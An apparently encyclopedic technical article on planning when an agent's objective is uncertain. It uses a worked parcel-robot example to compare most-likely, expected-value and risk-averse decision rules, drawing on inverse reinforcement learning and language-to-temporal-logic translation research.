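# Risk-averse planning when the objective is inferred and uncertain

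## Acting when the objective is uncertain

Planning with an uncertain objective means choosing what to do for a person without knowing exactly what that person wants. Robots and other software agents face this problem when they take their aims from a command, demonstrations, or a reward function (a formula, written by an engineer, that scores behaviour), because such input usually fits more than one aim. The agent must then act while holding several candidate objectives, each with its own probability. Risk-averse planning methods give up some of the average result to limit the damage if one of the less likely candidates turns out to be right.

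*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026) presents this line of work as a way to put into practice three principles that the computer scientist Stuart Russell published in 2019. The principles are that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, that it is initially unsure what those preferences are, and that human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. They do not specify how the machine should act while it is still unsure.

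### The parcel example

A person tells a robot to fetch a parcel. The direct route crosses a patch of ground of a type the robot has never encountered. The person did not mention the ground, so the robot considers three hypotheses about it. Under H1, with probability 0.55, the ground does not matter. Under H2, with probability 0.35, the person would like the robot to avoid it when that is easy. Under H3, with probability 0.10, the robot must not touch it, since it might be wet cement or somebody's seedlings.

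The robot can cross the patch, cut across its corner, take a detour that touches its edge, or stay put. Each number below is an action's return, meaning its expected total reward if the hypothesis at the head of the column is true.

| Action | H1 (0.55): ground does not matter | H2 (0.35): avoid it where easy | H3 (0.10): must not touch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: cross the patch | 10 | 4 | −40 |
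| B: cut its corner | 8 | 6 | −10 |
| C: detour that brushes the edge | 5 | 5 | −1 |
| D: stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best action is A under H1, B under H2, and D under H3, but the robot has to choose an action without knowing which hypothesis is correct. The detour, C, is not the best action under any of the three, so a robot that plans for a single hypothesis will never take it. Staying put scores 0 under every hypothesis. This convention makes scores comparable across hypotheses, and some decision rules are sensitive to it.

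*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) is the source of the example. An engineer, Alice, wants a robot to reach a target over lawns and dirt paths, and she writes a reward function that favours speed and discourages driving on grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered. Her function gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

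### Policies, rewards and returns

The usual model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states (where the robot and the parcel are, for instance), a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state after an action, and a reward function that scores states or state-action pairs. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. Some versions stop after a fixed number of steps, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. Others run indefinitely and multiply rewards by another factor of γ, a number below 1, at each step, so later rewards count for less.

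A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Running a policy once produces a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states and actions that occur. Because transitions can be random, the same policy may produce different trajectories. The policy's return under a reward function r is the average total reward over these trajectories, written v(π, r) in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021).

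Researchers often assume that the reward is linear. They describe a trajectory ξ by a list of measurable quantities called features, φ(ξ), and set its reward to the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). The features are known, so only the weights w are uncertain. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this form and computes φ(ξ) by adding up the features of every state the trajectory visits.

Three features are enough to generate the parcel table. The first is a delivery score that drops as the route gets longer (10 for A, 8 for B, 5 for C and 0 for D). The second is the number of squares inside the patch that the robot drives over (3, 1, 0 and 0), and the third is the number of squares it touches along the edge (2, 2, 6 and 0). The weight vectors are (1, 0, 0) for H1, (1, −2, 0) for H2 and (1, −16, −1) for H3. For example, crossing the patch (A) under H3 gives 10 − 3×16 − 2×1 = −40, as in the table.

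Assuming that the reward is linear in the features also saves computation. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, write the return of a policy as its expected feature counts multiplied by the weights, so a planner that has the counts can score the policy under any hypothesis with almost no extra computation. They argue, correctly, that the assumption need not be restrictive, since a feature can itself be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, but someone still has to choose suitable features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that if their lava world had encoded terrain as colour values, probably no weighting of those values would have come close to the true reward.

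Some objectives concern the order of events, which a score for each state does not capture. In *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, Shah, Li and Shah (2019) consider a robot that learns to set a dinner table from a teacher who always puts the dishes down before the cutlery. This order may be a rule or a coincidence. The candidate objectives are formulas in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements on sequences of events, and the robot assigns a probability to each formula, as the parcel robot does with H1 to H3.

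### From human input to a posterior

The probabilities 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 are a posterior over objectives: what the agent gives each hypothesis after it has taken the human input into account. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, gave a general recipe for computing one. It treats anything a person does as a choice c from a set of options C. A second ingredient, the grounding function ψ, translates each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score a trajectory but has no value for a sentence or the press of an off switch. The person is then assumed to be noisily rational: the better an option's behaviour scores under their true reward, the more likely they are to choose it, though they sometimes choose a worse one. Bayes' rule turns this around:

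P(r | c) = (1/Z) · P(r) · exp(β·r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β·r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in C. P(r) is the prior, the probability of the reward function r before the input arrived, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The parameter β measures how rational the person is. At β = 0 they choose at random, so the input carries no information. As β approaches infinity they always choose the best option, so each choice rules out any reward function under which another option would have scored higher.

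Suppose that the robot could show the person routes B and C, and that the person chose B. With β = 1, a person for whom H1 is true makes that choice with probability 0.95, since B scores 8 and C scores 5. Under H2 the probability is 0.73, and under H3 it is about 0.0001. Multiplying by the prior and rescaling gives 0.67 for H1, 0.33 for H2 and almost nothing for H3. One answer has all but eliminated the dangerous hypothesis, yet it has barely separated the other two: the odds of H1 against H2 have gone from 1.6 to about 2. (The example does not assume that this exchange took place, and keeps the probabilities in the table.)

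Demonstrations, corrections, comparisons and commands all fit the formula with different choices of C and ψ. For a command, Jeon and colleagues let C be the instructions the person might have given, and let ψ map each instruction to a uniform distribution over the trajectories consistent with it. They use the instruction "Do not go into the water" to show why the other instructions in C matter. A robot that never moves complies with this instruction, but a person who wanted a motionless robot would have told it to stay still.

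The same reasoning applies to the parcel, but it depends on whether the person had the patch in mind. If they knew about the patch and cared about it, they could have said "fetch the parcel, but keep off that ground", so their silence is evidence against H3. If they never thought of the patch, the longer command was not among their options, and their silence is not evidence either way. Jeon and colleagues warn that an implicit set of options is not observed, and that a wrong guess about it can make the inference wrong.

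The model is still standard. Bajgar and colleagues use it for demonstrations, scoring an action in a given state by the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies it to several kinds of feedback at once.

### Why several objectives survive

Human input is scarce and noisy, so some doubt about the objective is to be expected. A more stubborn difficulty is that different objectives can predict exactly the same human behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) started from the set of all rewards consistent with a given policy. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir concluded that looking for a single answer was a mistake, and computed a probability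 distribution over reward functions instead. In their example, an expert keeps returning to one state, from which chance either leaves the expert there or leads to one of two others. The expert may value that state or either of the other two, and an observer cannot determine which from the behaviour.

More data does not remove this uncertainty. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch observed in 2021 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour is not enough to identify the reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends this result to comparisons, no number of which can distinguish two reward functions that rank all trajectories the same way.

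Suppose that all the robot's earlier demonstrations took place in a building with no such patch. The second and third parcel features were then 0 on every trajectory, so H1, H2 and H3 agreed on the return of each trajectory and on the probability of each demonstration. The likelihoods therefore cancel, and the posterior equals the prior however many demonstrations the robot sees. The robot's preference for H1 over H3 must have come from another source, such as general knowledge of how people feel about unfamiliar ground. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reason the same way about lava. They argue that reward functions that would have produced similar behaviour in training should get equal probability, whichever one Alice wrote.

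Uncertainty about the objective often doesn't matter, because the agent can use any of the remaining objectives if they all lead to the same behaviour. According to *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025), this is why much earlier work could ignore the ambiguity, and why problems appeared when researchers applied a learned reward in a new environment. The patch of ground is one such environment. Cao and colleagues showed that demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, can narrow the set of possible rewards, but someone has to arrange that variety in advance. *Asking Smarter Questions* builds on recent evidence that a robot can detect which features the teacher has left unspecified from statistical patterns in the teaching data. It uses that information to choose what the robot asks.

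### Chance in the world is a different problem

Uncertainty about the objective resembles uncertainty about the outcomes of actions, which planners have studied for much longer. Suppose the robot knows the person's reward function exactly, but the patch is slippery. It crosses without trouble 55% of the time, loses some time in 35% of crossings and falls in the remaining 10%, with returns of 10, 4 and −40. For one crossing, these numbers are the same as in row A of the table, but the two situations differ when the crossing is repeated. Over a thousand crossings of slippery ground, about a hundred end in a fall, for a total return of −4,000, and the other nine hundred more than make up for that with about 6,900. If the objective is uncertain instead, what the person wants is the same on every trip, so if H3 is true, all thousand crossings are violations.

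Uncertainty about the environment and uncertainty about the objective also call for different remedies. A robot can learn how slippery the ground is by driving on it, but it can't learn from this whether the person minds unless the person reacts.

Javed et al. and Brown et al. use the standard terms epistemic uncertainty, for what the agent does not know about the reward, and aleatoric risk, for the randomness of transitions. They note that most risk-sensitive reinforcement learning deals with aleatoric risk under a single known reward. *Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (2026), for example, plans for agents that cannot fully observe their state and protects against the worst part of the distribution of outcomes. In that paper, α = 1 means no caution and smaller values mean more, the reverse of the convention used here. Such a planner could work perfectly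 and still drive through the seedlings, because the reward function it receives may not penalize doing so.

In Javed and colleagues' formulation, the quantity at risk is the return v(π, R), where R is the unknown reward. This return is already averaged over chance outcomes, and so are the entries in the parcel table. If crossing under H1 brought 20 half the time and 0 the other half, the table would still show 10, and a rule that works from the table would give the same result despite the spread.

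The two kinds of uncertainty can also mix in human choices. Someone who prefers the detour may care about the ground or may dislike gambles. *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026) criticises the common assumption that people maximise expected utility, because that assumption can lead a learner to confuse what people value with how they weigh uncertain outcomes. The paper instead draws on cumulative prospect theory, a descriptive model of how people judge risky choices. An agent that ignores the distinction may mistake a dislike of risk for an objective, and its posterior will then be wrong before it applies any decision rule.

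### The decision rules

A posterior describes what the agent believes about the objective. Turning it into behaviour takes a further step, a decision rule, and several are in use:

- Under the most-likely rule, the agent plans for the single hypothesis with the highest probability.
- Under the expected-value rule, it maximises the return averaged over all hypotheses, each weighted by its probability.
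- Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, it picks the behaviour whose lowest return over the hypotheses is highest.
- Under the regret rule, it first works out for each hypothesis how much a behaviour loses against the best one for that hypothesis, and then makes the largest such loss as small as possible.
- Under a tail-average rule (CVaR, for conditional value at risk), it maximises the average return over the worst fraction 1−α of the probability, such as the worst 5% when α is 0.95.
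- Under a chance constraint, it requires a result to hold with probability at least 1−δ and accepts failure in the remainder.

In the parcel table the first four rules pick four different actions. For the last two the choice depends on α and δ.

Bajgar and colleagues show the same divergence in a small grid world. Their learner knows the reward of every tile except one, for which its prior has mean −1 and standard deviation 10. It sees a single demonstration, which would be optimal whether or not the unknown tile is worth crossing. It must then plan from a corner where the unknown tile lies on the short route to the goal. If it plans with the posterior mean, it crosses the tile, because crossing is worth 8.0 and going round is worth 5.2. Subtracting two standard deviations from the mean lowers the value of crossing to 2.7, so the learner goes round. The demonstration and the posterior are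 the same in both cases, so the example isolates the effect of the planning rule. It cannot show which route is right, because it has only one unknown tile and Bajgar and colleagues chose the penalty themselves.

Brown and colleagues suggest that how cautiously a robot acts should depend on the stakes. A self-driving car that detects an unknown object on the road should treat it as a hazard and slow down or change lanes. A robot vacuum that encounters an unfamiliar floor pattern risks much less by continuing, and if it avoided every new pattern, it would leave much of the floor dirty.

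## Acting on the most likely objective

The most-likely rule is the simplest of these decision rules. It treats the most probable hypothesis as certain. In the parcel example, the most probable hypothesis is H1, so the robot crosses the patch (A).

There is a good case for acting on the most likely objective. The robot has only one planning problem, which any standard planner can solve. Its behaviour is also easy to explain. It crossed because it assumed the ground does not matter, and anyone told this can correct the assumption if it is wrong. The detour (C) can't be explained this way, because it makes sense only as a compromise between hypotheses.

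The most-likely rule also does not compare returns across hypotheses. A rule that averages the columns of the table has to assume that a point under H1 is worth the same as a point under H3, which nobody has established. The most-likely rule uses only one column, so it would still select A if every number under H2 were multiplied by 100. It would also select A if the −40 under H3 became −4,000,000, because it ignores how bad the outcomes are under less likely hypotheses.

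### Fitting a single reward

In inverse reinforcement learning the rule takes the form of maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimation. Choi and Kim (2011), in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the case for it. They kept the Bayesian model of Ramachandran and Amir, but where those two had averaged the posterior, Choi and Kim looked for its highest point:

R_MAP = argmax_R [log P(X | R) + log P(R)]

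Here X is the set of demonstrations, and the two terms are the logarithms of the likelihood and the prior. The algorithm starts from some reward function, works out the best policy for it, and shifts the reward in the direction that raises the posterior. It repeats these steps, reusing an earlier policy whenever it is also the best one for the new reward. The algorithm may stop at a local maximum of the posterior.

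Choi and Kim object to the posterior mean because it includes many reward functions that fit the demonstrations badly. Each is improbable, but together they have enough probability to shift the mean substantially. Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other jumps back to the left end. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end and 1 at the right end, so the expert always chooses the first action. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward stays at the left end once there, while the optimal policy for the MAP reward matches the expert's. Return is linear in the reward function, so planning for the mean reward is equivalent to the expected-value rule, and the example counts against that rule too. The policy for the mean reward is known to be worse here because Choi and Kim set the true reward. In general,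 a policy that departs from the demonstrations is not necessarily wrong, since the model allows for an expert who makes mistakes.

Their experiments support the MAP estimate less than their summary suggests, because its advantage over the mean seems to depend on a good prior. In grid worlds, they measured how much value the learned policy lost compared with the expert's, and reported that MAP was consistently better than the mean. This is true for the runs with a Gaussian prior, the distribution from which they had drawn the true weights. In the smallest problem, MAP lost 0.16 and the mean lost 2.21. With a uniform prior, the MAP weights were further from the truth than the mean weights in all four problems where both methods have results, and in one of the four the MAP policy lost 1.63 while the mean policy lost 0.35.

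The computational advantage is clearer. Sampling the posterior took much longer to converge than the gradient method, and the gap grew with the number of weights. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Process* (2012) adds that under a Gaussian prior, finding the MAP reward can become a convex quadratic program, which standard solvers handle reliably.

Choi and Kim also proved that several earlier algorithms, including maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, compute a MAP estimate under a suitable choice of likelihood and prior. A learner that outputs one fitted reward may therefore be following the most-likely rule even if its designers never mention a posterior. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) infers what people want from the state they have left their surroundings in. Its main algorithm keeps a single estimate because sampling was slower and noisier,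 and the paper leaves risk-averse use of the full distribution to future work. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also fits a single estimate of both the expert's reward and the expert's beliefs about how the world works, although it notes that approximating the full posterior is feasible.

### Splitting a hypothesis

Suppose somebody rewrites the robot's list of hypotheses more carefully and splits H1 in two. The ground does not matter under either new hypothesis, but under H1a the person would like the parcel left by the door, and under H1b they would like it left on the table. Each has probability 0.275. The drop-off point does not affect the route, so the four routes have the same returns under H1a and H1b as they had under H1. H2 still has probability 0.35, which now makes it the most likely hypothesis, so the robot cuts the corner (B).

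The world and the robot's opinion of each route are unchanged, and the probability that crossing the patch returns 10 is still 0.55. Dividing H1 into six variants of about 0.092 each and H2 into four of 0.0875 each makes H3 the most likely hypothesis at its original 0.10, so the robot stays put (D). Depending on how the hypotheses are divided, the rule can produce any of the three actions that are best under some hypothesis.

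The obvious remedy is to merge hypotheses whose differences don't matter. This is easy for H1a and H1b because their returns are identical. But if H1b made the corner slightly more attractive than H1a does, someone would have to decide how similar two hypotheses must be to count as one, and that decision could change the chosen action.

For a continuous posterior the same defect appears in the choice of parameters. Let w be the penalty for each square of the patch that the robot drives over, and let the robot's beliefs about w follow the density

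p(w) = ½·exp(−w/2), for w > 0

This density is highest at w = 0, which is H1's weight, so the robot crosses. Another engineer might prefer to work with θ = ln w, a common way to keep a penalty positive. The density has to be rescaled so that every range of penalties keeps its probability, which gives

p(θ) = w·p(w) = (w/2)·exp(−w/2)

Its peak is at w = 2, which is H2's weight, so the robot cuts the corner. Both engineers assign the same probability to every statement about the penalty, such as "the penalty is below 1". They disagree about the most likely penalty only because the peak of a density depends on the scale used to measure the penalty.

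Posteriors that come from sampling also have this problem. Brown and colleagues represent the posterior by N sampled reward functions, each with weight 1/N, so the weights alone do not identify a most likely one. Finding it requires the density, which depends on the choice of parameters.

If the evidence can separate the hypotheses, enough of it will narrow the posterior until the peak hardly moves, which is a fair defense of the rule. But some hypotheses remain plausible after any amount of evidence, as the parcel robot's earlier demonstrations showed.

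### Acting only when one reading is left

A more careful version of the rule keeps the advantage of planning for a single objective, but applies only when the evidence has ruled out the alternatives. Two recent systems do this for commands in ordinary language, which they translate into temporal logic for a planner.

*ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds the formula one piece at a time. At each step, a large language model proposes the next operator, such as "eventually", or the next basic statement, such as "the robot has picked up the red box". The system asks the model the same question ten times, discards malformed answers, and measures confidence as the share of the remaining answers that agree.

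In practice, the model may use two names for the same object, which splits that object's share of the answers. In one example from Sundarsingh and colleagues, half the valid answers name a red box, a quarter a red package and a quarter a green bottle. The system compares the wording of the answers numerically and merges the first two because their similarity is above a cut-off of 0.75. This gives the box three quarters of the answers and the bottle one quarter. They acknowledge that a cut-off set too high leaves synonyms apart, and one set too low merges different objects.

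They could now take the most frequent answer, but language models are often confident and wrong. They turn instead to conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how much doubt to tolerate:

1. They collect 200 commands for which they know the correct formula. For each, they find the lowest share that the correct piece received at any step, and subtract it from 1. A high score means that the right answer nearly got lost somewhere.
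2. They sort the 200 scores. For a target of 95% they take the 191st from the bottom, and call it q.
3. For a new command, every answer with a share of at least 1 − q goes into a set. If q were 0.7, the red box alone would pass. If q were 0.8, the green bottle would pass as well.

If the set holds one answer, the system adds it to the formula and moves on. If it holds several, a second language model answers the same question, and the system keeps only the answers that both models' sets contain. If there are still several left, the user chooses among them. When the correct answer is not on the list, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure. (The calibration scores in step 1 take the lower of the two models' shares, so the cut-off covers both.)

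The method guarantees that the final formula is correct with at least the target probability. This guarantee holds on average over commands from the same source as the calibration commands, not for each command separately, and it assumes the user picks the correct answer whenever it is offered. It holds even if the model's confidence scores are inaccurate, but poor scores make the sets larger and the questions more frequent.

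Sundarsingh and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o as the main model and DeepSeek v3 as the second, on delivery and transport commands:

| Target | Correct, with second model | Commands that needed the user | Correct, without second model | Commands that needed the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 95.33% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 2.5% | 97% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 4% | 98.2% | 36.5% |

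When the second model was available, the user had to help with 0%, 0.279% and 0.378% of individual steps. The most-likely rule, which takes the main model's most frequent answer at every step, got 87.4% right on a separate sample of 182 commands. The small shortfalls against the target are within the range expected from ten rounds of 20 test commands each.

The system performs worse on other kinds of tasks, such as relaying messages or answering a visitor's questions. At the three targets, 79.5%, 80.5% and 84.5% of its formulas were correct, and it consulted the user on only 3.5% to 6% of commands. Most of the errors came from sets that did not contain the right answer, so the system had little indication that its formulas were unreliable.

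Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, object that a planner executes one formula and has no use for a set of them. Their system lets any translator produce a formula and then either accepts or withholds it. First, a filter turns away instructions that look unlike the familiar ones. For the rest, a language model translates the formula back into English and another model grades how well the result matches the instruction. The system also translates the instruction five times and checks how many of the formulas are logically equivalent. The average of the two signals is a suspicion score. To set the threshold, the system looks for the highest score at which

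(wrong formulas accepted in calibration + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where n is the number of calibration examples and α is the error budget. With 200 examples and a budget of 10%, up to 19 wrong formulas may pass.

The error budget bounds the probability that a formula is both wrong and accepted, counted over all instructions, including those whose formulas the system withholds. The error rate among accepted formulas can be much higher. At a 10% budget, the system accepted 34.7% of translations into signal temporal logic, which adds time intervals to LTL. If errors used up the whole budget, about 29% of the accepted formulas would be wrong. For SpaTiaL, a logic of spatial relations with a better translator, the system accepted 88.9%, and the same calculation gives about 11%. On LTL, where the translator was wrong at least half the time, the system withheld every formula at this budget when it pooled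 the difficulty levels. Wang and colleagues report acceptance rates rather than help rates because their system does not ask the user anything. Whoever deploys the system decides what happens after it withholds a formula.

Their results are also relevant to the rule of acting on the most likely objective. When the model's repeated attempts to translate an instruction into signal temporal logic agreed, the translation was still wrong 37.5% of the time. The benchmark contains 114 instructions that appear with conflicting correct formulas, and a score based only on the instruction and its translation cannot determine which formula is correct in a given case.

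Sundarsingh and colleagues found the same ambiguity in the command to avoid region 5 until reaching street 4 "while" delivering a pass. The command has two readings that are not equivalent, and they marked the one they had intended as correct. The guarantee is therefore about agreement with the people who wrote the calibration answers, so it doesn't cover a user who reads "while" differently. It also doesn't cover anything the command leaves out. For example, a robot could translate the unambiguous command "Fetch the parcel" correctly, with complete confidence, and still drive through the seedlings.

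One could apply the same idea to the hypotheses. In the parcel example, the smallest set that holds at least 90% of the probability is H1 and H2, so the robot would ask the person to choose between those two. The list leaves out H3, although a mistake is worst under H3, and a person whose objective is H3 would have to object unprompted. At a 95% target, the list includes all three. Splitting H1 does less damage than before, because the robot still asks, but with a longer list. Each question takes the person's time, and if nobody is there to answer, the robot is left with several objectives and no rule for choosing between them.

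## Maximising expected value over the possible objectives

The expected-value rule needs no threshold and always produces an answer. In the parcel example it gives these scores:

| Action | Calculation | Expected return |
|---|---|---|
| A: cross the patch | 0.55×10 + 0.35×4 + 0.10×(−40) | 2.9 |
| B: cut its corner | 0.55×8 + 0.35×6 + 0.10×(−10) | 5.5 |
| C: detour that brushes the edge | 0.55×5 + 0.35×5 + 0.10×(−1) | 4.4 |
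| D: stay put | 0 | 0 |

The robot cuts the corner (B). Crossing (A) would be the best choice if H3 were false, but the small chance of a return of −40 lowers its expected value by 4 points.

Splitting a hypothesis does not change the result of this rule. H1a and H1b each add 0.275×10 to the score of A, for the same total of 5.5 as H1. The rule also works with a continuous penalty w, as long as the engineer averages w itself. Under the density in the previous section, the mean penalty per square is 2. If the engineer instead averages θ = ln w and converts back, the result is about 1.12, and the robot would plan for the wrong reward.

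### One reward function in place of many

The rule seems to require scoring every policy under every hypothesis, but there is a shortcut. Let ρ(s) be the number of times a policy π is expected to visit state s, with later visits discounted by γ. The policy's return under a reward function r is the sum of ρ(s)·r(s) over all states. If the robot considers reward functions r₁, r₂ and so on, with probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on, then

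Σᵢ Pᵢ·v(π, rᵢ) = Σᵢ Pᵢ Σₛ ρ(s)·rᵢ(s) = Σₛ ρ(s)·[Σᵢ Pᵢ·rᵢ(s)] = v(π, r̄)

where r̄ is the average reward function, the expression in square brackets. Swapping the two sums is legitimate because ρ depends on the policy and on how the world works, and not on which reward function is the true one. The best policy on average is therefore the best policy for r̄, and an ordinary planner can find it by solving a single problem.

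In the parcel example, the average of the three weight vectors is (1, −2.3, −0.1). With these weights, cutting the corner scores 8 − 2.3×1 − 0.1×2 = 5.5, as in the table. A robot that is certain the person's weights are (1, −2.3, −0.1) would act exactly like a robot that is unsure which of H1, H2 and H3 is true, although none of the three hypotheses has those weights.

Ramachandran and Amir proved this result in 2007 in terms of loss, the shortfall in value from the best policy for the true reward. They use a norm to combine the losses at every possible starting state into one number, and claim that the policy for the average reward minimises the expected value of that number for every norm. Their proof works when the norm adds the losses, but not when it takes the largest one. Suppose two separate rooms each have a left and a right door, and two hypotheses are equally likely. The left doors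 lose 2 under the first hypothesis and nothing under the second, and the right doors do the opposite. Each door loses 1 on average. Going left in both rooms gives a largest loss of 2 under one hypothesis and 0 under the other, while going left in one and right in the other gives 2 under both. A tiny bonus for the left door in one room and the right door in the other would make the mixed policy best for the average reward, though its expected largest loss is almost double that of going left in both. The shortcut still works for the expected return from a given start, which is all that the parcel robot needs.

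Maximising expected return is the same as minimising expected regret, the average shortfall from the best policy for each hypothesis, because the best policy's return does not depend on what the robot does. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this to identify harmless uncertainty. If the smallest achievable expected regret in an environment is zero, the policy for the average reward is optimal there under every reward function still possible under the posterior. In the parcel example, a robot that knew the objective would earn 7.6 on average (10, 6 or 0, weighted by probability), so the expected regret of cutting the corner is 2.1.

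Ramachandran and Amir also preferred the mean as an estimate of the reward, because the highest point of a posterior with several peaks represents it poorly. They tested their method on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states and imperfect simulated experts, and it lost less value than Ng and Russell's algorithm. They also showed that Ng and Russell's algorithm is a MAP estimate when the expert is perfect and the policy is fully known, so the experiment comes close to comparing the posterior mean with the MAP estimate. But the two methods used different priors, so the result doesn't settle the disagreement with Choi and Kim.

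A system can follow the expected-value rule without computing a posterior. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network to predict rewards from human behaviour, using examples with known rewards and minimising squared error. The mean minimises squared error, so with enough data the network outputs the average reward given the behaviour. They prove that planning for this output is optimal in the limit, assuming that the people the system meets later behave like those in the training data.

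Many researchers dislike the rule because, as the shortcut shows, it leads to the same behaviour for any two posteriors with the same mean, even if one is much wider. In the appendix of *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reject the rule for their lava robot because it would ignore the uncertainty they had estimated. This is a serious problem for terrain that never appeared in training, because the posterior for its weight is just the prior. If the prior is symmetric around zero, the mean weight is zero, and the robot drives over the unknown terrain as if it were certain that the terrain didn't matter. The parcel robot does better only because its prior allows the ground to be neutral or bad but never good.

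### When the agent can still learn

Swapping the two sums fails if the robot's behaviour changes what it finds out. Suppose the robot has two parcels to fetch over the same ground. The detour (C) goes past the person's window, and if they see the robot there, they call out what they think of the patch. They can't see the other routes.

A robot that plans for the average reward cuts the corner twice and earns 11.0 on average. A robot can earn more by taking the detour first, listening, and then choosing the best route for the objective the person has revealed. This plan earns 4.4 on the first trip and 7.6 on the second, for a total of 12.0. No single reward function leads to this plan. A robot that already knew the reward would have nothing to learn at the window, so if the detour were its best route for the first parcel, it would also be its best route for the second.

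The places the robot visits on its second trip now depend on what the person says, and therefore on which reward function is true. So ρ differs for each rᵢ and can't be taken out of the sum. The robot can still maximise expected return, but it must compare whole plans, including how each plan responds to the evidence it might produce.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats both situations in one model. A human and a robot play a game in which they receive the same reward, but only the human knows what the reward is. The game is equivalent to a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state. Here, the hidden part is the objective. An optimal robot needs only the current state and its posterior over objectives, not the whole history of the game.

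"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" gives an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. The human's preference θ lies between 0 and 1, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior over θ. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose the human makes two staples, and the robot expects this exactly when θ is below 1/3. Its posterior is then uniform between 0 and 1/3, so it acts as if θ were the mean, 1/6. Ninety staples are worth 75 on average and the mixture is worth 50, so it makes staples. The robot only needs to compare average rewards because the game ends after its move, which leaves it no chance to learn more about θ.

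The human's move differs because it also influences the robot. For a human with θ = 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02, and one of each is worth 1. But two staples would lead the robot to make 90 more, worth 45.9 to this human, whereas one of each would lead it to make the mixture, worth 50. The human should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. Because the best demonstration sometimes scores lower by itself than another would, a robot that assumes people always choose the highest-scoring move will misread a person who is trying to teach it.

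Exact planning in a POMDP takes a lot of computation. In the original formulation, the number of actions to consider grew exponentially with the number of possible objectives. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human knows the objective as well as everything the robot knows. This made larger problems solvable. In the solutions, the human taught the robot, and the robot got more reward by treating the human's actions as teaching.

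### The case for averaging

People who defend the expected-value rule usually start from a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s. Suppose that an agent can rank any two gambles, that its rankings never run in a circle, and that no outcome is so good or so bad that odds cannot compensate for it. Suppose also that if the agent prefers X to Y, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting some third thing instead, a condition called independence. The theorem shows that an agent that meets these four conditions ranks gambles by the expected value of some numerical score for the outcomes.

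Risk-averse rules break the independence condition. For example, a robot might maximise its average return over the worst 20% of the probability. For the detour, this 20% is made up of all of H3, which has probability 0.1, and another 0.1 from the other hypotheses, so the detour scores (0.1×(−1) + 0.1×5)/0.2 = 2. Cutting the corner scores −2, crossing scores −18 and staying put scores 0, so the robot takes the detour.

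Suppose we add a hypothesis H0, with probability one half, under which the person has lost interest in both the parcel and the ground. The probabilities of the other hypotheses are halved. Every action scores 0 under H0, so H0 gives no reason to prefer any route. Yet the worst 20% for the detour is now mostly H0, with an average of −0.25, and the robot stays put. If the person then says that they still want the parcel, the robot returns to its old posterior and sets out on the detour, although beforehand it would have committed to staying put in this case. Under the expected-value rule, adding H0 halves every action's score and keeps their order the same, so the robot never reverses itself like this.

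On this view, the returns should express caution, not the decision rule. If cutting the corner seems reckless, perhaps the return for leaving a tyre mark in somebody's seedlings should be lower than −10. If it were below −21, the expected-value rule would choose the detour. That is a reasonable answer when the returns measure how the person ranks gambles, but the theorem only shows that some such score exists for a consistent agent. The robot's returns come from a few demonstrations or a remark about a parcel, so they may not be that score.

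### Policies that no other policy beats

Another argument for the rule does not assume that the robot assigns probabilities to the hypotheses. Each policy has a vector of returns, one for each hypothesis. The vector is (10, 4, −40) for crossing, (8, 6, −10) for cutting the corner and (5, 5, −1) for the detour. If the robot chooses at random between policies, its vector of expected returns is the average of theirs, weighted by the probability of choosing each. The set of achievable vectors is therefore convex, meaning that it contains the straight line segment between any two of its points.

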